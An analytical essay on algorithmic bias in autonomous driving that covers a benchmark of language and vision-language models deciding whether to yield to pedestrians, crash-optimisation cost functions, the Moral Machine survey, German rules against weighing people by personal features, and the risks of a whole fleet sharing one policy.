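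Suppose a lane is 3.5 metres wide and the model predicts that everyone walks at 1.4 metres per second. It forecasts that a pedestrian will clear the lane in 2.5 seconds. Someone who walks at 0.8 metres per second needs 4.4 seconds, so a car that plans to arrive after 3 seconds would have to detect the error and brake late. A good model avoids this by measuring the person's speed over the first few steps, but it has little to measure while the person is still standing at the kerb.

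*Discovering and Understanding Algorithmic Biases in Autonomous Pedestrian Trajectory Predictions* tests two path-prediction models for age and gender bias on three datasets. Such tests measure how accurately a model predicts pedestrians' paths, not whether a car yields to them. A gap in accuracy between groups would also have a different cause from a bias copied from drivers, since it could arise even if every recorded driver had treated pedestrians equally.

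### Asking a language model whether to stop

Some researchers use general-purpose models to make driving decisions. These models learn from huge collections of text and images that contain stereotypes. Yoldas and colleagues tested whether these stereotypes affect the models' decisions to stop for pedestrians, using FairYield, a benchmark they describe as the first of its kind.

The researchers started with 23,812 images, each with a single labelled pedestrian, from three driving datasets. For the language models, they selected 3,346 images in which someone close to the car was about to cross, and confirmed this from the next frame. These models took only text, so a vision-language model described each scene in at most five sentences. The researchers removed any mention of the pedestrian's gender and discarded descriptions that implied the car had to stop, which left 3,157 scenes.

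They then made copies of each scene that differed only in an added description of the pedestrian, such as "female", "Muslim" or "wheelchair user". The descriptions covered gender, ethnicity, religion, disability, age, skin tone and wealth, and some copies combined two characteristics. Including the unmodified versions, there were about 584,000 texts. The researchers call this paired method the "All Else Being Equal" test. If a model's answer changes between two copies of a scene, the added description must be the cause.

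Matched photographs are hard to obtain, so Yoldas and colleagues used what they call a self-consistency test for VLMs. They first asked the VLM whether the pedestrian intended to cross and whether stopping the car was both necessary and sufficient for the person to cross safely. They kept only the images for which it answered yes. They then asked it whether the car should stop, and separately asked it to classify the pedestrian by gender, ethnicity and other characteristics. Finally, they grouped the pedestrians by the model's own classifications and compared how often it answered that the car should stop for each group.

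A consistent model would output that the car should stop in all of these images, since it has already output that stopping is necessary, so there could be no difference between groups. Researchers don't have to label the pedestrians for this test, but it measures how the model treats people it classifies as Black or female, which may differ from how it treats people who actually are Black or female.

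The table shows the main results. The typical yield rate is the median over all the groups tested.

| Model | Input | Typical yield rate | Examples of differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | Text | About 70% | 61% for women, 92% with no gender stated, 10% for "paralysed" |
| Llama-3.1 | Text | Almost 100% | 95% for "paralysed", at least 99.6% for all other disability descriptions |
| Mistral | Text | Almost 100% | 98% for women, 97% for men |
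| GPT-4o | Text | Almost 100% | About half a point between some religions |
| Qwen-3-VL | Images | 30% | 35% for women, 28% for men |
| SPHINX | Images | 15% | 20% for Black and 10% for White pedestrians |
| Qwen-2.5-VL | Images | 8% | 7% for fair skin, 0% for dark skin |
| LLaVA-NeXT | Images | 1% | 50% for Indian pedestrians, under 4% for most other ethnicities |

Qwen-3 had by far the largest differences among the language models. It also had low yield rates for people described as nonspeaking or as having ADHD, and some combinations of gender with disability, ethnicity or age lowered its rate further. Mistral yielded less often for several descriptions of age and disability. Yoldas and colleagues could not include GPT-4o in the image test because it refused to guess the characteristics of people in photographs, a safeguard against profiling.

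### Why "paralysed" changed the answer

The paired test shows that the added words changed the models' answers, but not why. All four language models yielded less often when the text described the pedestrian as paralysed. Possible explanations are prejudice against disabled people and an apparent contradiction in the text. The text describes someone as about to cross the road and then as paralysed, so a model may infer that the person will not move into the car's path. That would still be a dangerous mistake, because many people with paralysed legs cross roads in wheelchairs, but the remedy would be different, since the model would need more information about disability. Contradiction is a poor explanation for how rarely Qwen-3 yielded to people with ADHD, who walk like anyone else.

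Qwen-3's yield rate fell from 92% in scenes that didn't state the pedestrian's gender to 61% when the pedestrian was female. This comparison has a similar complication, because adding any sentence about the pedestrian might have lowered the rate, perhaps by drawing attention away from the traffic. Researchers could check this by adding an irrelevant sentence, such as one saying the pedestrian has a blue bag. Comparing women with men avoids the problem because both versions contain an added description. In that comparison, Qwen-3 yielded significantly less often to women.

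Yoldas and colleagues also recorded only the more probable of the two answers. If one word lowers the probability of "yes" from 51% to 49%, the decision flips, as it does in a driving model that always takes the more probable action. Qwen-3's large gaps could therefore come from modest shifts in many borderline scenes. Llama-3.1's probabilities might shift just as much without changing its answers, because they start close to 100%.

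### How many of the differences are reliable?

Yoldas and colleagues compared yield rates with chi-square tests and counted a difference as significant at the 5% level. Taken one at a time, the seven characteristics give 214 possible pairs of descriptions per model. If the descriptions made no difference, about 11 of those pairs would be expected to appear significant by chance. The researchers mention no correction for this. A common correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, which would lower the threshold to about 0.02%. Qwen-3's difference between women and people of unstated gender and Llama-3.1's result for "paralysed" would easily pass. Judging by the rounded figures, Mistral's one-point difference between women and men would not.

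The chi-square test also treats the two sets of answers as if they came from different scenes, so it loses the main advantage of the paired design. GPT-4o's half-point differences amount to about 16 scenes out of 3,157. If the answer changed in only 16 scenes, always in the same direction, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. If it changed in 60 scenes one way and 44 the other, the net difference would be the same but could easily be due to chance. A test that counts only the scenes where the answer changed would distinguish these cases.

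The image results are much less reliable. The VLMs' earlier outputs indicated that the car needed to stop in every image, but their later outputs typically called for a stop in only 1% to 30% of them. A model this inconsistent is unfit to control a car regardless of its biases, and a gap of a few percentage points between groups may reveal little about how a competent model would behave.

The groups also contain different photographs. Dim light may make a VLM more likely to label someone dark-skinned and less likely to recommend stopping. This could produce a difference like Qwen-2.5-VL's even if skin tone had no influence on the decision. That model's yield rate was also higher for "brown" than for "medium", so it doesn't fall steadily with darker skin. Yoldas and colleagues acknowledge that the self-consistency test is less robust than the paired test and that the surroundings may affect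 it.

Some groups were probably very small. SPHINX's highest yield rate, 21%, was for pedestrians it labelled as Indian, but this rate did not differ significantly from the others, even though its 20% rate for Black pedestrians was significantly higher than its rate for White pedestrians. The likely reason is that SPHINX labelled very few people as Indian. A small group could also explain LLaVA-NeXT's 50% rate for Indian pedestrians, since that model almost never stops.

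### Did the models inherit this from drivers?

Yoldas and colleagues conclude that general-purpose models can inherit human driving biases, and point out that Qwen-2.5-VL's preference for lighter skin matches the American experiments. But SPHINX showed the opposite preference. When several models are tested on many characteristics, some results will match human behaviour by coincidence.

Qwen-3's results poorly match how human drivers behave. In the research that Haddad and colleagues reviewed, drivers mostly yielded more often to women than to men, whereas Qwen-3 yielded less often to women. Goddard and colleagues cite a 1992 experiment in which drivers yielded more often to pedestrians with a cane, and Haddad and colleagues cite an English study that found no significant difference for people with a wheelchair or walking stick. Neither suggests that a model would learn from drivers to stop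 less often for disabled people. Qwen-3 may instead have absorbed stereotypes or odd associations from text unrelated to driving. This kind of bias is harder to predict because researchers cannot detect it by watching drivers at a crossing.

The models are also a poor guide to current driving software. They date from 2023 to 2025, and all except GPT-4o are small, with about 7 to 13 billion parameters. Yoldas and colleagues chose small models partly because they had limited computing resources and partly because large models are difficult to run inside a car. None of the models had additional training for driving, and they had to answer with one word, without first working through the scene. A single image or a five-sentence description lacks most of what a car would measure, such as the pedestrian's exact distance and whether the car can still stop in time.

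A company that put a VLM in a car would probably train it further on driving data and combine it with other software. That training might remove these biases, leave them in place or add new ones learned from the recorded drivers. So while the benchmark shows that some general-purpose models change their advice because of irrelevant personal details, it does not estimate how often any car on the road does.

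Details such as a pedestrian's gender could reach a driving decision through a written description of the scene. In some research systems, one model describes the street in words and a second model uses the description to decide what to do. When Yoldas and colleagues had a vision-language model describe their 3,346 scenes, they had to remove 258 mentions of the pedestrian's gender, which they had not asked for. A developer could filter out such words, but would first have to know that the model adds them.

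## Could a car be told to value some lives above others?

Developers could also favour some people on purpose, most obviously through crash-optimisation software. When a car can no longer avoid a collision, this software compares the remaining paths and picks the one with the lowest expected harm, based on someone's decision about what counts as harm.

### Age in a cost function

A simple cost function adds up the danger to everyone on a path $u$:

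$$C(u) = \sum_i w_i\, p_i(u)\, H_i(u)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the car hits person $i$, $H_i$ is how badly the collision would injure them on a scale from 0 to 1, and $w_i$ is a weight that the programmer can set for each person. Imagine that a car's brakes have partly failed and only two paths remain. On path A it has a 50% chance of hitting a 70-year-old, and on path B a 55% chance of hitting a 25-year-old. With invented injury values, three versions of the function give these costs:

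| Version | Path A (70-year-old) | Path B (25-year-old) | Path taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same injury value for everyone | 0.50 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.22 | A |
| Injury value adjusted for frailty | 0.50 × 0.6 = 0.30 | 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.22 | B |
| Frailty, plus a weight of 0.5 for over-65s | 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15 | 0.22 | A |

The first version treats both people alike, so the car takes path A, which has the lower chance of a collision. In the second, the programmer enters a higher injury value for the older person, and the car turns towards the younger one. The third halves the weight given to anyone over 65, perhaps because they have fewer years left to live, and the car takes path A again.

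An explicit weight for age is direct discrimination, and anyone with access to the code can find it. A rule to cause the least injury is harder to classify. Expected injury depends on age, sex, disability and protective equipment, so the rule shifts risk between groups without naming any of them. A learned system could do this without anyone deciding that it should. Lim and Taeihagh warn that algorithms can pick up correlations that penalise pedestrians for their gender, age or physical health.

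How the software treats disabled people depends largely on what it estimates. Software that minimises injury may protect someone whose body is easily hurt. Moura worries about software that estimates each person's likelihood of survival. If someone would probably die even in the gentler of two impacts, such software would give little weight to sparing them the harder one.

### The helmet paradox

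Suppose a car must hit one of two motorcyclists. A rider without a helmet would suffer an injury of 0.5 and a rider with one an injury of 0.3, so a car that minimises injury aims for the helmet. If the car chooses at random when the riders are equally protected, a rider's expected injury in this crash is:

| | Other rider has no helmet | Other rider has a helmet |
|---|---|---|
| Rider without a helmet | 0.25 | 0 |
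| Rider with a helmet | 0.30 | 0.15 |

If a car that had to hit one of two motorcyclists were programmed to hit the one wearing a helmet, each rider would be better off without a helmet whatever the other did, although both would be safer if both wore one. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Few motorcyclists would leave their helmets at home because of it, since helmets protect them in every other kind of crash. But the car would still hit a rider because they had taken a precaution.

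A programmer can remove the penalty by giving every rider the same injury value. The car then chooses at random between a rider with a helmet and one without, and the average injury rises from 0.3 to 0.4.

### Forty million decisions

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) asked the public what a car should do in crashes like these. The experiment's website, launched in June 2016, presented 13 dilemmas per session. In each one, staying on course killed one group of characters and swerving killed another, and users clicked on the outcome they preferred. Each group had one to five characters, drawn from a set of 20 that included babies, elderly people, doctors, criminals and pets. The researchers collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

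The size of each preference is how much more often users spared one kind of character than its opposite. Users spared the young 49 percentage points more often than the old (about 75% of the time versus 25%). *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) reports a gap of 35 points for people of higher social status over those of lower status and 12 points for women over men. The strongest preferences were for humans over pets (58 points) and larger groups over smaller ones (51 points).

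The strength of these preferences varied between countries. Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into three clusters. Users in the "Eastern" cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, favoured the young and people of higher status less strongly than users elsewhere. Users in the "Southern" cluster, made up of Latin America and places with French influence, favoured the young, people of higher status and women more strongly. Users from countries with greater economic inequality also treated rich and poor characters less equally. A manufacturer that followed local opinion would therefore have to change how much an old or poor person's life counts when a car crosses a border.

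### Should public preferences guide the software?

Awad and colleagues think policymakers should at least know what the public thinks, though they do not want carmakers to copy these results into software. They argue that people will refuse to buy driverless cars, or to tolerate them on the road, if they find the cars' ethical rules unacceptable. But Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* describes earlier surveys of nearly 2,000 people in which participants thought a car should value occupants and pedestrians equally but preferred to buy one that put the occupants first.

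Paulo and colleagues defend a role for public opinion on other grounds. Democratic lawmaking routinely draws on ordinary people's preferences, and research has found no good evidence that professional philosophers' moral intuitions are more reliable than anyone else's.

The philosopher John Harris, whose criticism Paulo and colleagues discuss, replies that majorities are not necessarily right. He compares the experiment to finding out whether the world is flat by asking people which answer they would prefer. Paulo and colleagues respond that majorities are not necessarily wrong either, but accept that society must be able to dismiss a majority's wish to sacrifice a minority for dubious reasons. This is a large concession, because a preference for saving people of higher status looks like such a wish. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) ask what would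 have happened if the website had made people choose between Black and White pedestrians. The totals might have revealed a racial bias, but that would not mean people wanted racist cars.

The respondents also selected themselves. Awad and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their sample as close to the internet-connected, tech-savvy population interested in driverless cars. Forty million answers make random error tiny but don't correct for self-selection, because more visitors of the same kind would give much the same result.

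Another problem is that the website gave people no option to treat everyone equally. In a survey of 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, Bigman and Gray gave some participants the original two options and others a third, to treat both groups the same. When the choice was between women and men, 87.7% of participants with two options chose to save women, while 97.9% of those with three chose equal treatment. Support for saving children over elderly people fell from 96.1% to 22.2% when the third option was available.

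The third option did not mention killing, which may have made it more attractive. Bigman and Gray therefore reworded it in a second survey, asking whether the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. This time 92.6% wanted the car to ignore gender and 61.1% to ignore age, so a sizeable minority still favoured the young.

Awad and colleagues responded with data from 585,531 users who could adjust their results with sliders. The preference for the young remained strong, even though users could have moved the age slider to the middle. Paulo and colleagues suspect that people were reluctant to contradict the choices they had just made. The answer on age therefore depends heavily on how researchers ask the question, while the preference for saving women largely disappears once people can decline to choose.

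### The German answer

In 2017, Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving published rules, the ninth of which prohibits any distinction based on personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues note that this clashes with their respondents' strong preference for sparing the young. The same rule leaves open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many. The rules also prohibit those involved in creating the risk from sacrificing people who are not involved.

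In 2021, Germany put a similar ban into its road traffic law. According to Hölzer (2025) in *Enter Technico*, the law requires a driverless car's accident-avoidance system to be designed to avoid and reduce harm. If the system cannot avoid harm altogether, it must give human life the highest priority. If every option endangers human life, it must not weigh people by their personal characteristics.

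The clause clearly rules out the age weight in the example above. Its effect on the frailty estimate is less certain. A lawyer could argue that any formula that uses age weighs people by age, or that the estimate weighs injuries, which the law requires the system to reduce.

### Is counting people compatible with the ban?

A rule to save the larger group need not use anyone's personal features. A car that only counts people would make the same choice if a 10-year-old and an 80-year-old swapped places. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that ignoring personal features only rules out some ways of deciding. The car still needs a rule for what to do, such as saving more people, staying on course or choosing at random. Their survey covered dilemmas with one life on each side, and staying on course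 was the most attractive of the rules they tested. But they also describe a case in which staying on course would kill both a mother and her child, while swerving could save either one.

To minimise injuries, rather than the number of people hit, the software has to predict who will be injured. Suppose one path leads to two young adults, each with a 30% chance of serious injury, and another to one 80-year-old with a 70% chance. The expected number of serious injuries is 0.6 on the first path and 0.7 on the second, so a car that minimises injuries endangers the two young adults. A car that minimises the number of people hit, or assumes everyone is equally likely to be injured, endangers the 80-year-old. The ban is therefore easily compatible with minimising the number of people hit, but not with minimising injuries as accurately as possible.

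Even a simple count of people depends on the pedestrian detector. At the detection rates that Li and colleagues measured for Faster RCNN, a car would on average count four children as three people and four adults as 3.8. It would therefore give children less weight than adults, although nobody had programmed it to.

German criminal law raises a separate difficulty. According to Paulo and colleagues, the prevailing view is that killing one person to save another is at best excusable, and only for someone whose own life is at stake. That excuse would not cover a programmer, whose life is not in danger. Some scholars take a more permissive view.

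The public may be more comfortable with a car that saves the larger number of people than with one that chooses between people by their characteristics. In Bigman and Gray's first survey, 60.0% wanted to save more people even when they could choose equal treatment. For the reworded survey, Paulo and colleagues report that 81.6% wanted to save more people and 17.9% preferred equal treatment, but Hölzer believes the two figures are swapped. If he is right, the majority moved from saving more people to equal treatment between the surveys. Bigman and Gray mention only one substantial change, a new majority for sparing people who obey the law, so Paulo and colleagues' version is more plausible.

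### Are these crashes too rare to matter?

A common reply is that such dilemmas will hardly ever happen and that developers do not program cars to choose between people. It is plausible that they are rare, because they arise only when a car has too little room to stop but enough time and grip to choose between two paths, with someone in danger on each. But nobody has measured how often this happens, and Awad and colleagues consider it extremely hard to estimate. Drivers who die in crashes cannot report a dilemma, and those who survive may not have noticed one.

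There is better evidence that current cars could not make many of these choices. Hölzer, who works on driving ethics at Mercedes-Benz but was writing as a doctoral student, says that today's systems cannot reliably detect age, gender or social status, or always tell how many people are present. Moura, writing for a disability rights organisation, also concludes that AVs cannot perceive the distinctions these choices require. This may change, as the vision-language models that Yoldas and colleagues tested already sort pedestrians by gender and ethnicity, though not necessarily correctly.

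Hölzer also argues that cars should brake by default instead of swerving, because swerving creates risks that the software cannot predict well. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping already allows a car to swerve only if this is at least as safe for everyone as braking and does not cause a collision with another road user. Moura adds that braking and steering at the same time makes a skid more likely. A car that brakes in its lane does not have to compare the people ahead of it with the people it might hit by swerving.

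It is harder to establish what developers actually program. According to Freewheeling's *Why Doesn't the AV Industry Care About the "Trolley Problem"?*, a blog post that criticises the industry's reply, a Mercedes-Benz executive announced in 2016 that the company's algorithms would put passengers' lives first in some dilemmas. An executive's remark and a general denial are both weak evidence of what the code does. To check either, outsiders would need access to a company's planner or a way to run it through simulated crashes.

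### Sharing risk in ordinary driving

A car also distributes risk when no crash is imminent, for example by how much room it leaves a cyclist. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, designed a planner that tries to do this fairly. For every candidate path, it calculates each road user's risk as the probability of a collision times the expected harm. It rejects paths above a maximum acceptable risk unless no other path exists. It then scores the rest for comfort, progress and risk, with the risk part being

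$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R$$

- $J_B$ is the average risk to all road users.
- $J_E$ is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users.
- $J_M$ reflects the worst harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely.
- $J_R$ reduces how much the risk to a person counts if they are partly responsible for it, for example by breaking a traffic rule.

Suppose a car with one passenger overtakes a cyclist, and only the first two terms differ between its paths. With equal weights and risks in arbitrary units, the scores are:

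| Path | Passenger's risk | Cyclist's risk | Average | Difference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 5.5 | 1 | 6.5 |
| C | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

A planner that minimises only average risk takes path A, while the fairer planner takes B and accepts slightly more risk overall. But the fairer planner also ranks C above A, although C is no safer for the cyclist and far more dangerous for the passenger. The acceptable-risk limit might exclude C, but the example shows how much the ranking depends on the weights. Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights in their tests and say society should decide the final ones.

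Simulations of 2,000 traffic scenarios compared the ethical planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the car's own risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, those to pedestrians and cyclists were clearly lower with the ethical planner, while the car's own risks were similar with both. The simulated accidents were less conclusive, as there were few of them and the total harm to people outside the car was about the same with both planners.

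Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that this planner calculates risk only from the car's point of view. If a car overtakes through another driver's blind spot, its software may predict a safe pass with little uncertainty, but the other driver cannot predict what the car will do. Their planner also estimates how uncertain others are about the car's next move. In 683 simulated scenarios at junctions, merges and on a highway, the car took on 7.5% to 8.7% more risk than one that accounted only for its own risk, and the risk to each other road user fell by 8.4% to 22.3%. The researchers set the other road users' uncertainty by hand and did not simulate their reactions to the car, so the gains on a real street could be quite different.

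Geisslinger's planner accounts for some people being more easily hurt than others, but only in broad categories. It estimates harm from speed, mass, and the angle and place of impact, with separate formulas for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. It also assigns motor vehicles some responsibility because of their mass, whatever their drivers do. The designers deliberately left out age and gender, so the planner treats an 80-year-old pedestrian as no more fragile than a 20-year-old. If her real chance of serious injury is twice the formula's estimate, her real risk is also twice what the planner calculates.

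The responsibility term could further disadvantage some groups. A small child who runs into the road breaks a traffic rule, so the planner might give less weight to the child's risk. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that software cannot easily distinguish a careless pedestrian from one fleeing danger. They left this term out of their tests because the simulated road users did not react to the car.

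A developer could avoid the problem with frailty by using a frail person's injury value for every pedestrian. The car would not need to estimate anyone's age, and it would give everyone on foot the room that an 80-year-old needs. Journeys would be slower, and the people inside would sometimes face more risk.

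## Why does it matter that a whole fleet shares one policy?

A driver who leaves cyclists too little room endangers the cyclists on their own routes. If a company's software leaves too little room, every car in the fleet running that software endangers the cyclists it passes. The legal scholar Hin-Yan Liu argues in *Three Types of Structural Discrimination Introduced by Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) that a choice someone could morally defend in one crash can become discrimination when thousands of cars make it.

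### From one crash to a pattern

Liu borrows a case from the philosopher Patrick Lin in which a driver who cannot avoid a collision steers toward an elderly woman. The driver could give socially acceptable reasons, and may never face such a choice again. A fleet programmed to do the same would repeatedly put old women at risk, which Liu considers discrimination by age and sex. Liu thinks thought experiments about crashes obscure this because each covers a single decision, seen only from the driver's perspective.

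Liu describes three types of structural discrimination, one of which favours the people inside the car. In the classic trolley problem, the person who decides is in no danger, but carmakers have a reason to protect passengers because they want to please customers, who want to survive. A car designed around its passengers' safety might hit the lightest thing in its way, which would shift risk onto children.

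Bias can also come from the shared policy itself. A company can send one set of preferences to all its cars, or separate learning systems can arrive at similar behaviour because they have similar goals and constraints. Liu's example is a rule that steers a car towards the motorcyclist with a helmet. If every car follows it, careful riders permanently bear the extra risk. Liu also imagines deliberate favouritism through an "immunity device", a transmitter that makes cars steer away from its owner and towards somebody else. If companies sold it in several grades, cars would hit the person with the lowest grade.

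The last type concerns the streets. Liu notes that the growing American car industry encouraged laws against jaywalking in the 1920s, and suggests that cities might eventually ban people from roads designed for AVs, much as Copenhagen keeps them off the tracks of its driverless metro. This would divide people by whether they could afford to use the cars.

Lim and Taeihagh take up the argument about shared policies in their review, warning that the resulting discrimination is harder to detect because it emerges only as similar outcomes accumulate. Liu describes what would follow if cars shared a skewed preference, and calls the immunity device part of a dystopian scenario. Neither work measures how a real fleet behaves.

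### Equal averages, unequal burdens

Suppose one human driver in ten fails to yield, regardless of who is crossing. The chance that five in a row fail the same pedestrian is

$$0.1^5 = 0.00001$$

or 1 in 100,000. Now suppose that all cars share one policy, which always fails the same tenth of pedestrians. Cars still fail to yield in 10% of encounters, but for each person in that tenth, all five cars drive on. The table shows what happens to 100,000 pedestrians who each encounter five cars.

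| Cars that fail to yield, out of five | Pedestrians (independent drivers) | Pedestrians (shared policy) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59,049 | 90,000 |
| 1 | 32,805 | 0 |
| 2 | 7,290 | 0 |
| 3 | 810 | 0 |
| 4 | 45 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 10,000 |
| **Total failures to yield** | **50,000** | **50,000** |

A regulator who knew only the totals would find no difference. Most people are better off under the shared policy because 90,000 never have to wait, but the other 10,000 cannot cross until there is a gap in the traffic.

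Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, propose a measure that does distinguish the two cases:

$$H = \frac{\text{share of people whom every system fails}}{\text{product of the systems' failure rates}}$$

If the systems fail independently, $H$ is 1. For the shared policy in the table it is 0.1 divided by 0.00001, or 10,000.

The example is extreme, because a single policy does not treat the same person identically every time. A detector may miss a girl in a dark coat at dusk and detect her the next morning. Suppose instead that the policy fails a tenth of pedestrians 55% of the time and everyone else 5% of the time, and that each encounter is independent. The average failure rate is still 10%, but someone in the first group has a 1 in 20 chance of five failures in a row, compared with 1 in 3.2 million for anyone else.

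How much this concentration matters depends on the kind of failure. A pedestrian waiting at the kerb needs only one car to stop, so five failures are far worse than one. But a single failure can cause a collision. If five cars each independently miss 10% of people, 41% of pedestrians are missed at least once, compared with 10% under the shared policy. The total number of misses is the same, and the number of injuries probably is too. The main objection to a fleet that always misses the same people is therefore that it unfairly puts nearly all the danger on a few pedestrians.

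### Lessons from hiring

Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, by analogy with farmers who all plant the same crop. Most of the theory is about hiring. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate shared algorithm. The paper proves that, under fairly general conditions, both firms can have good reason to use the algorithm yet hire worse people overall than if both had relied on their own judgement. When both use it, the firm that hires second takes the next name on the same list, which may contain the same mistakes, whereas its own ranking would have been a fresh assessment. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) reports that the loss is limited.

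This result depends on firms competing for candidates, so it does not apply to cars, which do not compete for pedestrians. If one car yields to someone, the next can yield to them too.

The argument in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman, 2021) fits traffic better. It holds that arbitrary decisions are not normally a moral problem but become one in special circumstances, such as when many organisations use the same algorithm, or different algorithms based on the same data, and so keep excluding the same person. Suppose a detector has trouble with one unusual model of walking frame. In a single car this is a minor defect, but in a city full of cars with that detector it could stop the frame's owner from crossing the road. No law protects owners of that model as a group, and comparing miss rates by age or sex would not reveal the problem.

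Raghavan has since co-written a defence of monoculture, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). Hedden and Raghavan point out that if 100 people apply for 90 jobs, using a variety of algorithms changes which ten go without, but not how many do. They accept that this reply fails if firms hire everyone who scores above a fixed threshold, but they consider that unrealistic because it would mean that using a variety of algorithms created more jobs.

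The fixed threshold is realistic on the road. A detector's confidence threshold does not depend on how many people are in view, and no quota limits how many pedestrians a car can yield to. Varying the policy across cars could therefore reduce the number of people whom every car fails.

Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that a shared algorithm is especially dangerous for social groups. Sharing one would guarantee that some group lost out if every available algorithm were extremely biased against one group or another, but would guarantee that no group was shut out entirely if none were. Variety helps most when different algorithms have different biases. It may not help children, since all eight detectors that Li and colleagues tested missed children more often than adults, and a city whose cars used all eight would still be more dangerous for them.

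### Would different companies fail the same people?

Pedestrians also encounter human drivers, which weakens the effect of a shared policy. Suppose a fleet's policy always fails a particular woman, and the fleet makes up 20% of traffic. The other cars have human drivers, each of whom fails her 10% of the time. A random car then fails her 28% of the time, and the chance of five failures in a row is about 1 in 580. If the fleet makes up only 5% of traffic, the chance falls to about 1 in 15,600, which is still more than six times as high as with human drivers alone.

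If one company's cars fail someone, a second company's cars help her only if they don't fail her too. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined how often different companies' systems make mistakes on the same cases. It compared three commercial systems on each of 11 datasets of images, text and speech, none of them about driving. In one set of faces, the three systems misread the emotion in 16%, 32% and 32% of the images. If their errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong on 1.6% of the images, but they were all wrong on 6.6%, about four times as many. In all 11 datasets, the systems failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

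Toups and colleagues could not establish why the three systems failed on the same faces, because the companies disclose little about how they build them. Some images were difficult. The more the human annotators disagreed about a face, the more likely all three systems were to get it wrong, but the systems also failed together on some faces that the annotators found easy. Similarly, a distant child at night is hard for any camera to pick up, so cars with unrelated software could miss the same child.

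Shared training data is another possible cause, and Bommasani and colleagues tested it by training sets of models, each model for a different prediction task, such as whether someone was employed or had health insurance. In some sets, the models learned from the same people's records; in others, each learned from a separate sample. The models that shared data were generally more likely to fail the same individuals, with some exceptions. Error rates were almost identical with and without shared data, so the difference would not have shown up in accuracy figures. In American census data, $H$ was clearly above 1 for individuals but close to 1 for racial groups. Tests that only compare groups could therefore miss people whom every system fails.

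Sharing a base model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to their own task, had less predictable effects. In one experiment, models had to recognise earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Those built on CLIP, a base model for images and text, failed the same people less often than models trained from scratch, although Bommasani and colleagues had expected the opposite. Models that kept CLIP unchanged and trained only a final layer shared more failures than models that retrained all of it. Two AV developers could therefore start from the same base model and still build systems that fail different people.

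Outsiders cannot easily check how much AV companies' private training data overlap. Different sensors, such as lidar and cameras, should make shared failures less common, though this may help small children less. Differences between cities help less if a company uses the same software in all of them, because pedestrians everywhere it operates face the same weaknesses.

Researchers could partly answer the question with detectors they already have. Faster RCNN and Cascade RCNN each missed about 26% of the children in Li and colleagues' images. If their errors were independent, about 7% of the children would have been missed by both detectors, compared with about 26% if the detectors had exactly the same weaknesses. The published miss rates do not show how many children both missed, but anyone with both detectors' outputs could count them.

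### Feedback into the next training data

A fleet may also influence the recordings its next version learns from. The hypothetical model that learned from Portland's painted crossing turned stopping rates of 59% for White and 49% for Black pedestrians into 100% and 0%. If its developer trained the next version on equal parts of the original recordings and the fleet's own, the stopping rates in the combined data would be 79.5% and 24.5%. The gap would grow from 10 points to 55 without any human driver changing their behaviour.

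Pedestrians may react too. Those for whom cars rarely stop might take another route, so the next model would have fewer examples of people like them. They might wait for a gap in the traffic, and the model could learn that people who look like them do not intend to cross. Or they might step out to force the cars to stop, and the model might learn that such people are unpredictable. Later cars could then be more cautious around them, so feedback does not always make a bias worse.

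A fleet's record can also look better than it is when pedestrians avoid the streets where it drives. If half of the 10,000 pedestrians to whom the shared policy always fails to yield stopped using those streets, the overall failure rate would drop from 10% to 5.3%. The company could report that its cars failed to yield about half as often, although it had not changed the software.

All this is conjecture. Liu suggests, without data, that people at greater risk might avoid certain streets, but only in the thought experiment about immunity devices. To demonstrate the full loop, researchers would have to show that pedestrians change their behaviour when AVs fail them, that a company trains on the resulting recordings, and that its next model treats those people worse.

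Developers can also break the loop by leaving the fleet's own driving out of the data that the model learns to imitate, or by searching the logs for near misses and training the model to avoid them. But if a car never detected a pedestrian, its log may not show a near miss. Developers would then learn of it only if someone found the pedestrian in the raw recording or the pedestrian complained.

### Is one policy easier to repair?

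The comparison with independent human drivers is too favorable to the humans, who do not appear to have acted independently in the first Portland experiment. The first car failed to stop in 51% of the Black men's crossings. If the second driver had failed independently at the same rate, two or more cars would have passed in 26% of crossings. The actual figure was 45%, so $H$ was about 1.7. For the White men, the expected figure was 19% and the actual one 22%. The experiment was small, and heavy traffic could produce the same pattern as drivers copying each other.

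Human experts can also make mistakes on the same cases. Toups and colleagues compared two dermatologists with two computer models on 656 images of skin lesions, and the dermatologists' results coincided more than the models' did. But on the darkest skin, both models were wrong about the same image 8.2 percentage points more often than independent errors would predict, while on the lightest skin this happened slightly less often than predicted. The dermatologists showed no significant difference by skin tone. Replacing people with software could therefore reduce shared failures overall and still concentrate them on one group.

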